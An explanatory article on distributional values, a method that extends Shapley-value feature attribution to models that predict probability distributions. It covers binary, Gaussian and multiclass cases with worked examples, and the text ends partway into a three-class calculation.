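# Distributional values: attributing a probabilistic model's prediction to its input features

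## Probabilistic predictions and the single number that standard attribution explains

A probabilistic model outputs a probability distribution over outcomes for each input, such as a probability for each possible diagnosis or next word, or a mean and a variance for a price. Feature attribution assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) its contribution to one prediction. The standard attribution methods divide a single number among the features, so explaining a distribution with them requires first reducing it to one number. In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to skip that reduction. Their distributional value is a random variable that describes how a feature changes the sampled outcome, for example from one class to another.

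The proposal generalises the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The other main family of attribution methods uses gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes as each feature changes slightly.

### What a probabilistic model outputs

A binary classifier that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan outputs one probability, say π = 0.9. The outcome itself is either 1 (repaid), with probability π, or 0 (defaulted), with probability 1 − π, so it follows a Bernoulli distribution. Because π determines the whole distribution, *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) treats a two-class prediction as essentially a scalar.

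With three classes, one number is no longer enough to specify the prediction. A common teaching example is the Iris dataset, where a classifier uses four measurements of a flower to assign it to one of three species. Its output is a triple such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose entries sum to one, so any two of them determine the third. A neural network usually computes such a triple from a real-valued score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. A language model does the same with a much longer list of classes, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

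A Gaussian regression model also outputs two numbers. For a house price, these might be a mean μ of 300,000 and a standard deviation σ of 40,000. A feature can change just one of them. For example, the postcode may shift only the mean, while a recent survey of the building may halve the standard deviation without moving the mean.

### The attribution game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that gives each group of players a payoff. A prediction can be treated as a game whose players are the n input features. A coalition S is a subset of features that keep their real values while the others are treated as absent, and its payoff v(S) is the model's output on that coalition.

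Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the absent features need substitute values. Franceschi and colleagues take these from a baseline, a set of fixed reference values, which they set to zero in their exposition. The payoff is then v(S) = f(x|S), where x|S agrees with the input x on the features in S and is zero elsewhere. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common alternatives that average the model's output over many inputs. The interventional payoff draws the absent features' values from some reference distribution, regardless of the present features' values. The conditional payoff averages only over inputs that are plausible given the present features. The two agree when the features are independent. When they are correlated, the interventional payoff can evaluate the model on feature combinations that never occur in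 the data, while the conditional payoff requires estimates that are hard to obtain.

The marginal contribution of feature i to coalition S is the change in payoff when i joins, v(S∪i) − v(S). It generally depends on who is already there. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), feature 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition and adds 1 if feature 2 is already present. An attribution therefore has to average over coalitions, and the general formula is

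φ_i(v) = Σ_S p^i(S) [v(S∪i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain i, and p^i(S) is the probability with which coalition S counts in the average. Franceschi and colleagues call the full set of these probabilities the coalition structure. Different structures give different methods. Leave-one-out scores put all the probability on the coalition of all the other features, so they record only what happens when i is the last to arrive. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives every coalition the same probability. The standard Shapley value uses

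p^i(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

which is the probability that, if the features arrive in a uniformly random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features, the empty coalition gets weight 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions gets 1/6, and the coalition of both other features gets 1/3.

In the product example, each feature joins first half of the time, so each receives 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, feature 1 receives 0 and feature 2 receives 1, because only feature 2 differs from its baseline value. Both attributions of the same prediction are correct, each relative to its own baseline.

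What recommends the Shapley weights is a uniqueness theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Only one rule satisfies the following four axioms for every game with numerical payoffs:

- Efficiency: the values of all features sum to the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the payoff receives zero.
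- Linearity: the value in a weighted sum of two games is the same weighted sum of the values in each.

The proof of uniqueness starts with games that pay 1 to any coalition containing every member of some group T, and 0 to all others. In such a game, features outside T receive nothing by the null player axiom, and each member of T receives 1/|T| by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the attributions in every other game. The theorem assumes that the payoff is already a number.

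### How SHAP applies this to models

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought these ideas together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). A SHAP explanation starts from a base value, the model's average prediction when no feature is known, and adds one number per feature, its SHAP value, to reach the actual prediction f(x). The payoff of a coalition is the expected prediction given the values of its members. If the prediction is 0.9 and the base value is 0.6, the SHAP values sum to 0.3.

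Enumerating every coalition of n features takes 2ⁿ payoffs, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact evaluation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature. It weights the coalitions so that, if the sample included every coalition, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a later algorithm, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. Although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that both algorithms typically compute the interventional version. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that exact computation is hard for several kinds of neural network, even with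 the simplest payoff, which uses a single fixed baseline. Two reports of "SHAP values" may therefore use different payoffs, and the values reported for neural networks are usually estimates.

### Where the distribution drops out

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks any removal-based explanation method into three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise the effect of removal. Debate over Shapley-based explanations has centred on the first choice, but the second is where the predicted distribution is reduced to a single number. Franceschi and colleagues note that, to get a numerical payoff from a probabilistic model, users normally select the probability of one class, take an expectation, or apply a loss function such as the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Each of these numbers can stay the same when the distribution changes.

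Suppose that adding a feature moves a three-class prediction from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the payoff is the probability of the first class, the feature's marginal contribution is zero, even though a fifth of the probability has moved from the second class to the third. A log-likelihood loss is also unchanged if the first class is the correct one, and computing it requires knowing the correct answer. In the house-price example, the building survey that halves the standard deviation gets no credit when the payoff is the mean.

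Sarpong and Commey's survey takes the logit of a target class as the standard payoff in multiclass problems, but softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a feature raises every logit by 1, each class gets a contribution of +1 even though the prediction has not changed. A class's logit can also rise while its probability falls, if the other logits rise more.

A user may choose a payoff that measures spread. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, compute Shapley values of conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains once some features are known. Their values identify the features that make a prediction more or less certain, which SHAP on a class probability does not. But entropy is still one number. If a feature changes the class probabilities from (0.5, 0.3,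 0.2) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the most likely class changes but the entropy does not. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of payoff determines which question the attributions can be used to answer.

A numerical payoff can be appropriate. A lender who cares only about a feature's average effect on the probability of default can use that probability as the payoff without losing any information they need. The problem arises when someone picks a class probability because the software requires a number, then treats the result as an explanation of the whole prediction.

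### One Shapley value per class

The obvious fix is to run the calculation once for each class, which gives every feature in a three-class prediction three Shapley values, each between −1 and 1. Franceschi and colleagues object that the user has in effect solved three separate games and has no principled way to combine the answers. Adding a feature's three values is useless because they always sum to zero. Class probabilities sum to one on every coalition, so whatever a feature adds to some classes it takes from others.

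The usual workaround is to add up the absolute values, Σ_c |φ_i(u_c)|, where u_c is the game whose payoff is the probability of class c. Franceschi and colleagues hold that this score has neither a clear interpretation nor useful properties. For a single coalition, the sum is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes. When the prediction changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), for example, the absolute changes add up to 0.4, and the amount of probability that moved is 0.2. But a Shapley value averages the changes over coalitions first, so movements in opposite directions cancel before the absolute values are taken.

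Suppose a three-class model has two features, and adding feature 1 first moves 0.2 of the probability from the second class to the third, while adding it second moves 0.2 back. The Shapley value gives each order a weight of 1/2, so feature 1's values for all three classes are zero and so is its combined score, even though it moves 0.2 of the probability in either order. In general, half the combined score is only a lower bound on the average amount of probability that the feature moves, and it is not the probability of any event.

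Noé and colleagues object to per-class values for a different reason. They think the ratios between probabilities are what matter in a distribution. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the probability of a class and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes it, yet both count as a contribution of 0.01. Whether that is a defect depends on the use. Someone screening for a rare disease may well care about the doubling, while someone asking how often the predicted class would change has reason to count the two rises equally. Both groups of researchers agree that separate calculations ignore how the classes are related. Franceschi and his co-authors had already argued this in *Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values*, a 2023 workshop paper on X-ray images.

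### Three questions behind similar names

The word "distributional" appears in several neighbouring methods, and the resemblance is misleading. The closest in name is the distributional Shapley value, which Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, devised to determine what a training example is worth. Here the players are training examples, and the payoff U(S) is the performance, for instance the accuracy, of a model trained on the examples in S. An ordinary Shapley value in this game depends on the dataset that happens to surround the example. A seller might compute a high value for a data point within their own dataset and find that it is worth little within the buyer's. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore average over datasets:

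ν(z; U, D, m) = E[φ(z; U, B∪{z})],

where B consists of m − 1 examples drawn independently from the data distribution D. They prove that this equals the expected gain in performance when z joins a random set of random size. The distribution in question is the source of the training data, and the result for each example is a single number. Li and Ting (2026), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, do attribute predictions to input features, under the name Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations, but their distribution is again that of the data.

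The uncertainty of the attribution itself is a separate question. KernelSHAP estimates its values from a limited number of altered inputs, so a second run can give different values. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) presents Bayesian versions of KernelSHAP and of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input. These versions give each feature a credible interval, such as a range that contains its importance with 95% probability. The importance is still a single number, and the interval shows how precisely it has been estimated.

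Distributional values describe how a feature changes a prediction that is a distribution. They are random because the model's output is random and because the feature joins a random coalition of other features. More computation narrows a credible interval towards a point, but a distributional value keeps its spread even when computed exactly.

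## Definition of distributional values for binary and Gaussian predictions

A marginal contribution is the difference between two payoffs. When the payoffs are probability distributions, subtraction has to be redefined, because the difference between two random outcomes depends on how they are related. Suppose a classifier gives a loan a 50% chance of repayment both with and without the applicant's age. If we toss a separate fair coin for each prediction, the two outcomes differ half the time, even though age has no effect on the prediction. Franceschi and colleagues avoid these spurious differences by using the same random draw for both outcomes. The only other change they make to the standard definition is to keep the coalition random instead of averaging over coalitions.

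### From two predictions to one random variable

The definition starts by separating what the model predicts from the chance in the outcome. For each coalition S, the outcome is

v(S, ε) = g(x|S, ε),

where ε is random noise with a fixed distribution and g is a deterministic rule that turns an input and a value of the noise into an outcome. The rule has to be exact: over many draws of ε, the outcomes must follow the distribution that the model predicts for x|S. Simulation software works in the same way when it turns a uniform random number into a coin toss or a normally distributed height. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) uses this construction to differentiate averages over random outcomes. It describes g as a sampling path and the distribution of ε as a base distribution.

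Feature i now enters. Its stochastic marginal contribution to S is

v(S∪i, ε) − v(S, ε),

with the same ε in both terms. This difference is itself random, and q_{i,S}(z) denotes the probability that it equals z. If the outcomes are 0 and 1, the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the outcome is a price, the difference can be any amount of money. With three or more classes, each non-zero difference identifies the class that the outcome left and the class it moved to.

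The last step is to draw the coalition S from p^i, independently of the noise. The distributional value ξ_i is the difference that results from the two draws. Its distribution is a mixture of the distributions for the separate coalitions:

q_i(z) = Σ_S p^i(S) q_{i,S}(z).

For continuous outcomes the same formula holds with probability densities. Any coalition structure will do, and the examples below use the Shapley weights.

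Franceschi and colleagues keep both the coalition and the noise random so that every value of ξ_i is a change that could actually occur. If they averaged the difference over coalitions for each value of the noise, the result could be 0.5 when the outcomes are 0 and 1, which is not a possible change between default and repayment. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) averages over coalitions in a setting where each player owns a distribution of data instead of a fixed dataset. One draw of every player's data defines an ordinary game with ordinary Shapley values, and repeated draws show how much those values vary.

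Because zero always means "no change", the distribution of ξ_i immediately gives a measure of a feature's overall importance, the probability of change:

ι_i = 1 − q_i(0).

For models that return only sampled outcomes, not probabilities, Franceschi and colleagues propose fixing the random seed. The user samples coalitions and seeds, then computes the feature's contribution to each sampled coalition under each seed, resetting the seed before every call to the model. Binary and Gaussian predictions don't require simulating the noise, because q_{i,S} has a simple formula in both cases.

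### Binary predictions

Let π_S be the predicted probability of outcome 1 when the model sees only the features in S. The noise ε is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rule is a threshold:

v(S, ε) = 1 if ε ≤ π_S, and 0 otherwise.

Since ε falls below π_S with probability π_S, the rule reproduces the prediction exactly.

Suppose feature i raises the probability of outcome 1 from 0.2 to 0.7. If ε is below 0.2, the outcome is 1 with or without the feature, and if ε is above 0.7, the outcome is 0 either way. If ε is between 0.2 and 0.7, which happens with probability 0.5, adding the feature changes the outcome from 0 to 1. If the feature instead lowered the probability from 0.7 to 0.2, the same values of ε would change the outcome from 1 to 0.

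In general, write Δ_S = π_{S∪i} − π_S for the change in probability. The contribution to coalition S is then

- +1 with probability max(Δ_S, 0),
- −1 with probability max(−Δ_S, 0),
- 0 with probability 1 − |Δ_S|.

For any one coalition, the outcome can change in only one direction. Averaging over coalitions gives the two numbers that determine the whole distributional value:

q_i⁺ = Σ_S p^i(S) max(Δ_S, 0) and q_i⁻ = Σ_S p^i(S) max(−Δ_S, 0).

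The feature changes the outcome from 0 to 1 with probability q_i⁺ and from 1 to 0 with probability q_i⁻. Every number is its positive part minus its negative part, and its absolute value is the sum of the two. It follows that

φ_i = q_i⁺ − q_i⁻ and ι_i = q_i⁺ + q_i⁻,

where φ_i is the standard Shapley value of the probability. The Shapley value is the average signed change in probability, and ι is the average size of the change. They agree in magnitude when the feature pushes the same way in every coalition. Otherwise ι is larger than |φ|, by twice the smaller of q⁺ and q⁻.

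The "change" in ι is a change in the sampled outcome, not in the predicted label. If a feature raises the probability of repayment from 0.6 to 0.9, the most likely outcome stays the same, but the sampled outcome changes 30% of the time. Explaining a system that approves loans based only on whether this probability exceeds 0.5 would require a different payoff.

Averages of absolute contributions are older than distributional values. *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) aims to measure how much each training example matters to a model. As in Ghorbani and colleagues' data valuation, the payoff is the trained model's performance. Adding an example can lower performance, so contributions can be negative. Liu compared keeping negative contributions, replacing them with zero, and taking their absolute value. With π_S as the payoff and the same weights, the resulting averages would be φ, q⁺ and ι,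 respectively.

Liu then trained two kinds of classifier on the 35 Iris flowers with the highest values and on the 35 with the lowest. Under the original Shapley value, the two groups gave identical accuracy, 100% for logistic regression and 93.33% for a support vector machine, which suggests that influential examples had ended up at both ends of the ranking. Under the absolute version, logistic regression reached 100% with the top group and only 60% with the bottom one, while the support vector machine reached 96.66% and 90%. But replacing negative contributions with zero did almost as well, and the experiment covers only one small dataset. It is better evidence that signed averages can hide influence than that the absolute value is the best remedy. Under the distributional definition, the absolute average for a binary prediction is the probability of an event, a meaning it lacks in Liu's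 version.

### Getting both numbers from a Shapley sampler

The formulas for q⁺ and q⁻ use the same differences Δ_S as the Shapley value, and many Shapley programs compute these differences one at a time. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that sampling either coalitions or orders of arrival can approximate the Shapley value. The sampler in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) picks a random order, builds one input with feature i and one without it, calls the model on both, and adds the difference to a running total. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* goes through each order from start to finish and reuses the payoff after one player joins as the payoff before the next joins. With ten features and 1,000 orders, this takes about 10,000 payoff evaluations in total, compared with 20,000 for separate pairs.

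To estimate a binary distributional value, the program keeps two totals for each feature, one of the positive differences and one of the sizes of the negative differences. Dividing each total by the number of orders gives estimates of q⁺ and q⁻. Their difference is the estimate of φ, and their sum is the estimate of ι. This requires no extra model evaluations, but existing Shapley values are not enough because the program has to separate positive from negative differences before averaging.

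Other Shapley algorithms don't compute the differences. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms partly by estimation strategy and distinguishes those that sample random orders from those that fit a regression. KernelSHAP fits a regression to solve for all the Shapley values together, so its output doesn't separate positive and negative parts. A user who wants ι has to switch to a sampler that compares predictions with and without each feature.

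When absent features take their values from many baselines instead of one, the probability of change ι depends on whether the averaging over baselines happens before or after ι is computed. Chen and colleagues point out that the order doesn't matter for the standard Shapley value with the interventional payoff, where averaging the model's output over baselines first gives the same answer as averaging the Shapley values for each baseline. But suppose a feature raises a probability by 0.2 relative to one baseline and lowers it by 0.2 relative to another, whatever the coalition. Averaging the payoffs first gives Δ_S = 0 and therefore ι = 0, while computing ι for each baseline and then averaging gives 0.2. A sampler that draws new replacement values for every order, as in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, would also give the larger value if it recorded positive and negative differences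 separately. Franceschi and colleagues use a single baseline in their experiments, so the two calculations agree there, but anyone who reports ι with several baselines should say which calculation they used.

### A two-feature example

Take a classifier with two features and the following predicted probabilities of outcome 1:

π_∅ = 0.2, π_1 = 0.7, π_2 = 0.4, π_12 = 0.5.

Each feature comes first in half of the orderings. Feature 1 raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.7 when it comes first and from 0.4 to 0.5 when it comes second. Feature 2 raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 when it comes first, but lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5 when it comes second.

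| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change when joining first | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Change when joining second | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| q⁺ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| q⁻ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value φ | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability of change ι | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.3, the difference between the full prediction of 0.5 and the starting probability of 0.2, and all of it goes to feature 1. A ranking by Shapley value would rank feature 2 equal to a feature that the model ignores, although feature 2 changes the sampled outcome one time in five. The probabilities of change add up to 0.5, but that sum has no special meaning because ι measures each feature separately and does not divide the prediction among them.

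### What the variance of a binary value measures

Franceschi and colleagues present uncertainty as one of the main gains of their method. The README of their code, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, lists the variance of a feature's contribution among the questions that distributional values can help answer. In their paper, they contrast features that consistently push towards one prediction with features whose behaviour is "unstable". A feature can have a large variance without being unstable in this sense. In the example above, feature 1 has the larger variance, but only feature 2 ever reverses direction.

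The reason is a short piece of algebra. The square of ξ_i is 1 when the outcome changes and 0 when it does not, so its average is ι_i. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

Var(ξ_i) = ι_i − φ_i².

The variance is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 for feature 1 and 0.2 − 0 = 0.20 for feature 2. Once φ and ι are known, the variance of a binary value adds no information.

It also combines two kinds of variation. Even with the coalition fixed, the contribution varies because the outcome is random: a feature that raises a probability by 0.5 changes the outcome for half the values of ε and leaves the rest alone. The size of Δ_S also varies from one coalition to another. Separating these gives

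Var(ξ_i) = Σ_S p^i(S) (|Δ_S| − Δ_S²) + Σ_S p^i(S) (Δ_S − φ_i)².

The two terms are 0.17 and 0.04 for feature 1, and 0.16 and 0.04 for feature 2. Removing the randomness of the outcome and keeping only the variation between coalitions would therefore not help either. Each feature's two contributions differ by 0.4, and the variance does not show that zero lies between them only for feature 2.

A feature's distributional value can have nonzero variance even if the feature changes the probability by the same amount in every coalition. For example, if a feature raises the probability by 0.5 in every coalition, the variance is 0.25. If it raises the probability from 0 to 1 every time, the variance is zero, because the outcome always changes in the same way.

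A feature reverses direction if q⁺ and q⁻ are both above zero. If only the Shapley value φ and the variance are available, the feature reverses direction exactly when the variance exceeds |φ|(1 − |φ|). Feature 1's variance equals this threshold, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it does not reverse direction. Feature 2's threshold is zero. In an income-prediction example, Franceschi and colleagues single out a feature with a Shapley value close to zero and a clearly non-zero variance, and infer that it repeatedly changes the outcome. This inference is correct when φ is zero, because the variance then equals ι and the changes split evenly between the two directions. The same variance would not justify the inference for a feature with a large Shapley value.

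### The XOR game

Cancellation is most severe in a game based on the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present. Franceschi and colleagues write it as a binary prediction with

π_∅ = 0, π_1 = 1, π_2 = 1, π_12 = 0.

Whichever feature is added first changes the outcome from 0 to 1, and whichever is added second changes it back to 0. Each feature therefore has q⁺ = q⁻ = 1/2, which gives a Shapley value of zero, a probability of change of 1 and a variance of 1, the largest a binary value can have. The predictions are deterministic, so all of the variance comes from the random coalition.

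Franceschi and colleagues argue that a Shapley value of zero counterintuitively suggests that the features are unimportant. The problem is clearer with a third feature that the model ignores, because all three Shapley values are then zero, while the probabilities of change are 1, 1 and 0.

Both Shapley values are zero here because of the efficiency and symmetry axioms, not because of an error in the formula. The prediction with both features is the same as with neither, so by efficiency the two attributions must sum to zero. By symmetry they must also be equal, so any numerical attribution that satisfies both axioms gives zero to each feature. The probability of change can be positive for both because it does not have to add up to the prediction. A user who needs attributions that sum to the prediction still needs φ, and can report ι next to it.

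The coalition structure also affects the distributional values here. Under the leave-one-out structure, each feature's value is −1 with certainty. The probability of change is still 1, but the user would not learn that the same feature can also raise the outcome.

### Gaussian predictions

For a Gaussian prediction, both the mean μ_S and the standard deviation σ_S can depend on the coalition. The noise ε now follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rule is

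v(S, ε) = μ_S + σ_S ε.

Subtracting the outcome without feature i from the outcome with it gives

(μ_{S∪i} − μ_S) + (σ_{S∪i} − σ_S) ε.

For a fixed coalition, this is a Gaussian variable whose mean is the change in the predicted mean and whose variance is the squared change in the standard deviation:

q_{i,S} = N(μ_{S∪i} − μ_S, (σ_{S∪i} − σ_S)²).

The distributional value is a mixture of these Gaussians, one for each coalition, with weights p^i(S).

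Suppose the house-price model has only two features, the postcode and the building survey. With neither, it predicts a mean of 250,000 and a standard deviation of 80,000. The postcode adds 50,000 to the mean and the survey halves the standard deviation, whether or not the other feature is present. The postcode's distributional value is 50,000 with no spread, because every possible price moves up by the same amount. The survey's value is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 40,000.

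That spread arises because the survey reduces the standard deviation of the predicted price. If the postcode is already known, the mean is 300,000 with or without the survey, but the standard deviation falls from 80,000 to 40,000. A price one standard deviation above the mean therefore goes from 380,000 to 340,000, a change of −40,000, and a price one standard deviation below the mean goes from 220,000 to 260,000, a change of +40,000. These changes compare prices at the same percentile of two predicted distributions, and do not mean that a survey would change what a particular house sells for.

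Unlike an attribution of the mean, the distributional value shows that the survey changes the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction becomes more or less precise. The survey halves the standard deviation, and its contribution is −40,000 × ε. If another document doubled the standard deviation from 40,000 to 80,000, its contribution would be +40,000 × ε. The two distributional values would be identical because the normal distribution of ε is symmetric around zero.

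For this reason Franceschi and colleagues suggest adding a sign tracker, which records whether σ_{S∪i} − σ_S is positive, negative or zero for each coalition. Averaging it over coalitions gives the probability that the feature widens the prediction and the probability that it narrows it. The survey's tracker is −1 for every coalition. The tracker doesn't record the size of the change, so a feature that narrows the prediction by 1 gets the same −1 as one that narrows it by 40,000. If a feature narrows the prediction in some coalitions and widens it in others, each sign has to stay attached to the matching part of the mixture, or a reader cannot tell which changes narrow the prediction and which widen it.

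The mixture can contain both Gaussians and single points. Suppose a feature raises the mean by 30,000 and cuts the standard deviation from 80,000 to 60,000 when it arrives first, but lowers the mean by 10,000 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged when it arrives second. Half of its distributional value is then a Gaussian centred on 30,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the other half is a single point at −10,000. The average is 10,000, the standard Shapley value of the mean, though neither half is centred there.

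Variance needs as much care here as in the binary case. For a Gaussian prediction it is

Var(ξ_i) = Σ_S p^i(S) (σ_{S∪i} − σ_S)² + Σ_S p^i(S) (μ_{S∪i} − μ_S − φ_i)²,

where φ_i is the Shapley value of the mean. The variance grows when the feature changes the predicted spread in either direction, and also when its effect on the mean differs between coalitions. As Franceschi and colleagues note, it generally differs from the standard attribution of the predicted variance σ_S². The survey reduces that variance from 6.4 billion to 1.6 billion, so its standard attribution is −4.8 billion, while the variance of its distributional value is +1.6 billion. To find out which features make a prediction more precise, it is simpler to compute Shapley values for σ_S or σ_S² directly. The distributional value is more useful for questions about the size of the change in the outcome itself.

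The probability of change is much less useful when outcomes are continuous. A Gaussian variable with any spread has zero probability of being exactly zero, so a coalition counts as a full change in ι even if the feature moves the mean by one cent. An obvious replacement is the probability of a change larger than an amount that matters to the user. For a threshold of 10,000, this probability is about 0.80 for the survey and 1 for the postcode. The explanation must then include the choice of threshold.

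Franceschi and colleagues suggest using Gaussian values for Gaussian processes and for the internal representations of variational autoencoders, but their experiments cover only binary and multiclass predictions. Gaussian processes are regression methods that predict a mean and a variance at every input, and variational autoencoders are neural networks that encode each input as a Gaussian distribution.

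## Transition probabilities for multiclass predictions and how to compute them

With two classes, an outcome that changes can only switch to the other class, so the change in probability determines how often it flips. With three classes, different flips can produce the same change in probability. Suppose adding a feature moves a prediction from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Class 1 loses 0.3 and class 3 gains 0.3, but some outcomes may have moved from class 1 to class 2 while others moved from class 2 to class 3. The two predictions alone don't determine how often each flip occurs, because that also depends on the noise they share. Franceschi and colleagues use Gumbel noise, which gives an exact formula for the probability of every flip. They introduced these flipping probabilities a year earlier, as the Categorical Shapley value, in *Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical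 Values*.

### Gumbel noise and the largest total

A draw ε from the standard Gumbel distribution falls below z with probability exp(−e^{−z}). A program can generate one by drawing a uniform number U between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln U). The Gumbel-argmax rule adds an independent draw to the score θ_j of each class and picks the class with the largest total:

v(S, ε) = the class j that maximises θ_{S,j} + ε_j.

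The chosen class then follows the softmax distribution exactly. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) traces the rule to Gumbel (1954) and Maddison and colleagues (2014), and *Fast-MWEM* (2026) recommends it as a numerically stable way to sample.

The proof is short, and the formula for flips uses the same steps. *Spatially Structured Regression for Non-conformable Spaces* (2024) starts by fixing the total of class j at some value x. Another class i has a total below x with probability exp(−e^{θ_i − x}). The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply. Including the density of class j's own total and integrating over x gives

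∫ e^{θ_j − x} exp(−e^{−x} Σ_i e^{θ_i}) dx = e^{θ_j} / Σ_i e^{θ_i},

which is the softmax probability of class j. Substituting u = e^{−x} turns the left-hand side into the integral of an ordinary exponential decay.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* is mainly about a smoothed version of the rule, which replaces the single winning class with a blend of classes. The blend becomes an exact sample only as a "temperature" setting approaches zero. Distributional values require an exact rule, so they need the original version.

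For the prediction above, we can use the logarithms of the probabilities as scores, because softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. The scores are (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61) without the feature and (−1.61, −1.20, −0.69) with it. If the noise is (0.8, 1.0, −0.5), the totals without the feature are (0.11, −0.20, −2.11), so class 1 has the highest total. With the feature they are (−0.81, −0.20, −1.19), so class 2 has the highest total. The prediction changes because the score of class 1 falls while the score of class 2 stays the same.

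### Which flips can happen

For a fixed coalition S, let β_j be the score of class j without feature i, α_j its score with the feature, and ν_j = α_j − β_j the change. Each entry Q(r, s) of the joint table is the probability that the outcome is class r with the feature and class s without it. A diagonal entry Q(r, r) is the probability that the outcome is r in both cases, and every other entry is the probability of a flip from s to r.

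Adding a feature can change the prediction from class s to class r only if it increases r's score relative to s's, so that ν_r > ν_s. This is because the noise is the same with and without the feature, so only the change in scores can reverse the order of the two classes. Therefore, for any pair of classes, a transition in at least one direction is impossible.

When the scores are logarithms of probabilities, ν_j is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Outcomes can therefore move from a class whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 to one whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.10, because the second probability has doubled. The same is true when the scores are a network's raw logits, because adding a constant to every logit changes neither the winning class nor the order of the ν_j. The calculation therefore needs only the model's probabilities.

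### A formula for every entry

Franceschi and colleagues derive the table by expanding a product over the other d − 2 classes into 2^{d−2} terms and showing that at most d − 1 of them are non-zero. The same result follows more quickly from the difference between the two winning totals.

We number the classes so that ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … ≥ ν_d, and suppose class r wins with the feature and class s wins without it, where r < s. Let x = α_r + ε_r and y = β_s + ε_s be the winning totals. Then x − y ≤ ν_r because class r loses without the feature, and x − y ≥ ν_s because class s loses with it.

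Every other class j has to lose both times, so its noise must be below both x − α_j and y − β_j. The limit x − α_j is the stricter one if ν_j is larger than x − y, and y − β_j is stricter otherwise. The numbering makes this easy to keep track of. If x − y lies between ν_{k+1} and ν_k, the limit with the feature applies to classes 1 to k, and the limit without it applies to classes k + 1 to d. Multiplying the probabilities for all these classes by the densities of ε_r and ε_s gives

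e^{α_r + β_s} · e^{−x−y} · exp(−A_k e^{−x} − B_k e^{−y}),

where A_k = Σ_{j≤k} e^{α_j} and B_k = Σ_{j>k} e^{β_j}. The classes r and s appear only in the first factor. The rest can be integrated once for each k and then reused for every pair of classes.

Write w_k = e^{ν_k} and D_k = A_k + w_k B_k. Integrating over all x and y whose difference lies between ν_{k+1} and ν_k gives

c_k = (w_k − w_{k+1}) / (D_k D_{k+1}).

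A flip from s to r can happen for any k from r to s − 1, so its probability needs the sum of the c_k over that range. Running totals provide these sums: start with C₁ = 0 and set C_{k+1} = C_k + c_k. The result is

Q(r, s) = e^{α_r + β_s} (C_s − C_r) for r < s, and Q(r, s) = 0 for r > s.

The diagonal comes from the same argument with a single winner:

Q(r, r) = e^{α_r} / D_r.

Franceschi and colleagues write the same c_k using the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}):

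c_k = [σ(ln B_k − ln A_k + ν_k) − σ(ln B_k − ln A_k + ν_{k+1})] / (A_k B_k).

Sorting the classes takes O(d log d) time. Computing all the A_k, B_k, c_k and C_k then takes O(d), and filling in the whole table takes O(d²). If two neighbouring classes have the same ν, then c_k = 0 and the outcome never flips between them. With only two classes, the result reduces to the binary formula.

### A three-class example in full

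In the example, class 3 has the largest change in score and class 1 the smallest, so the order is 3, 2, 1. Using probabilities in place of e^{α} and e^{β}, the calculation is:

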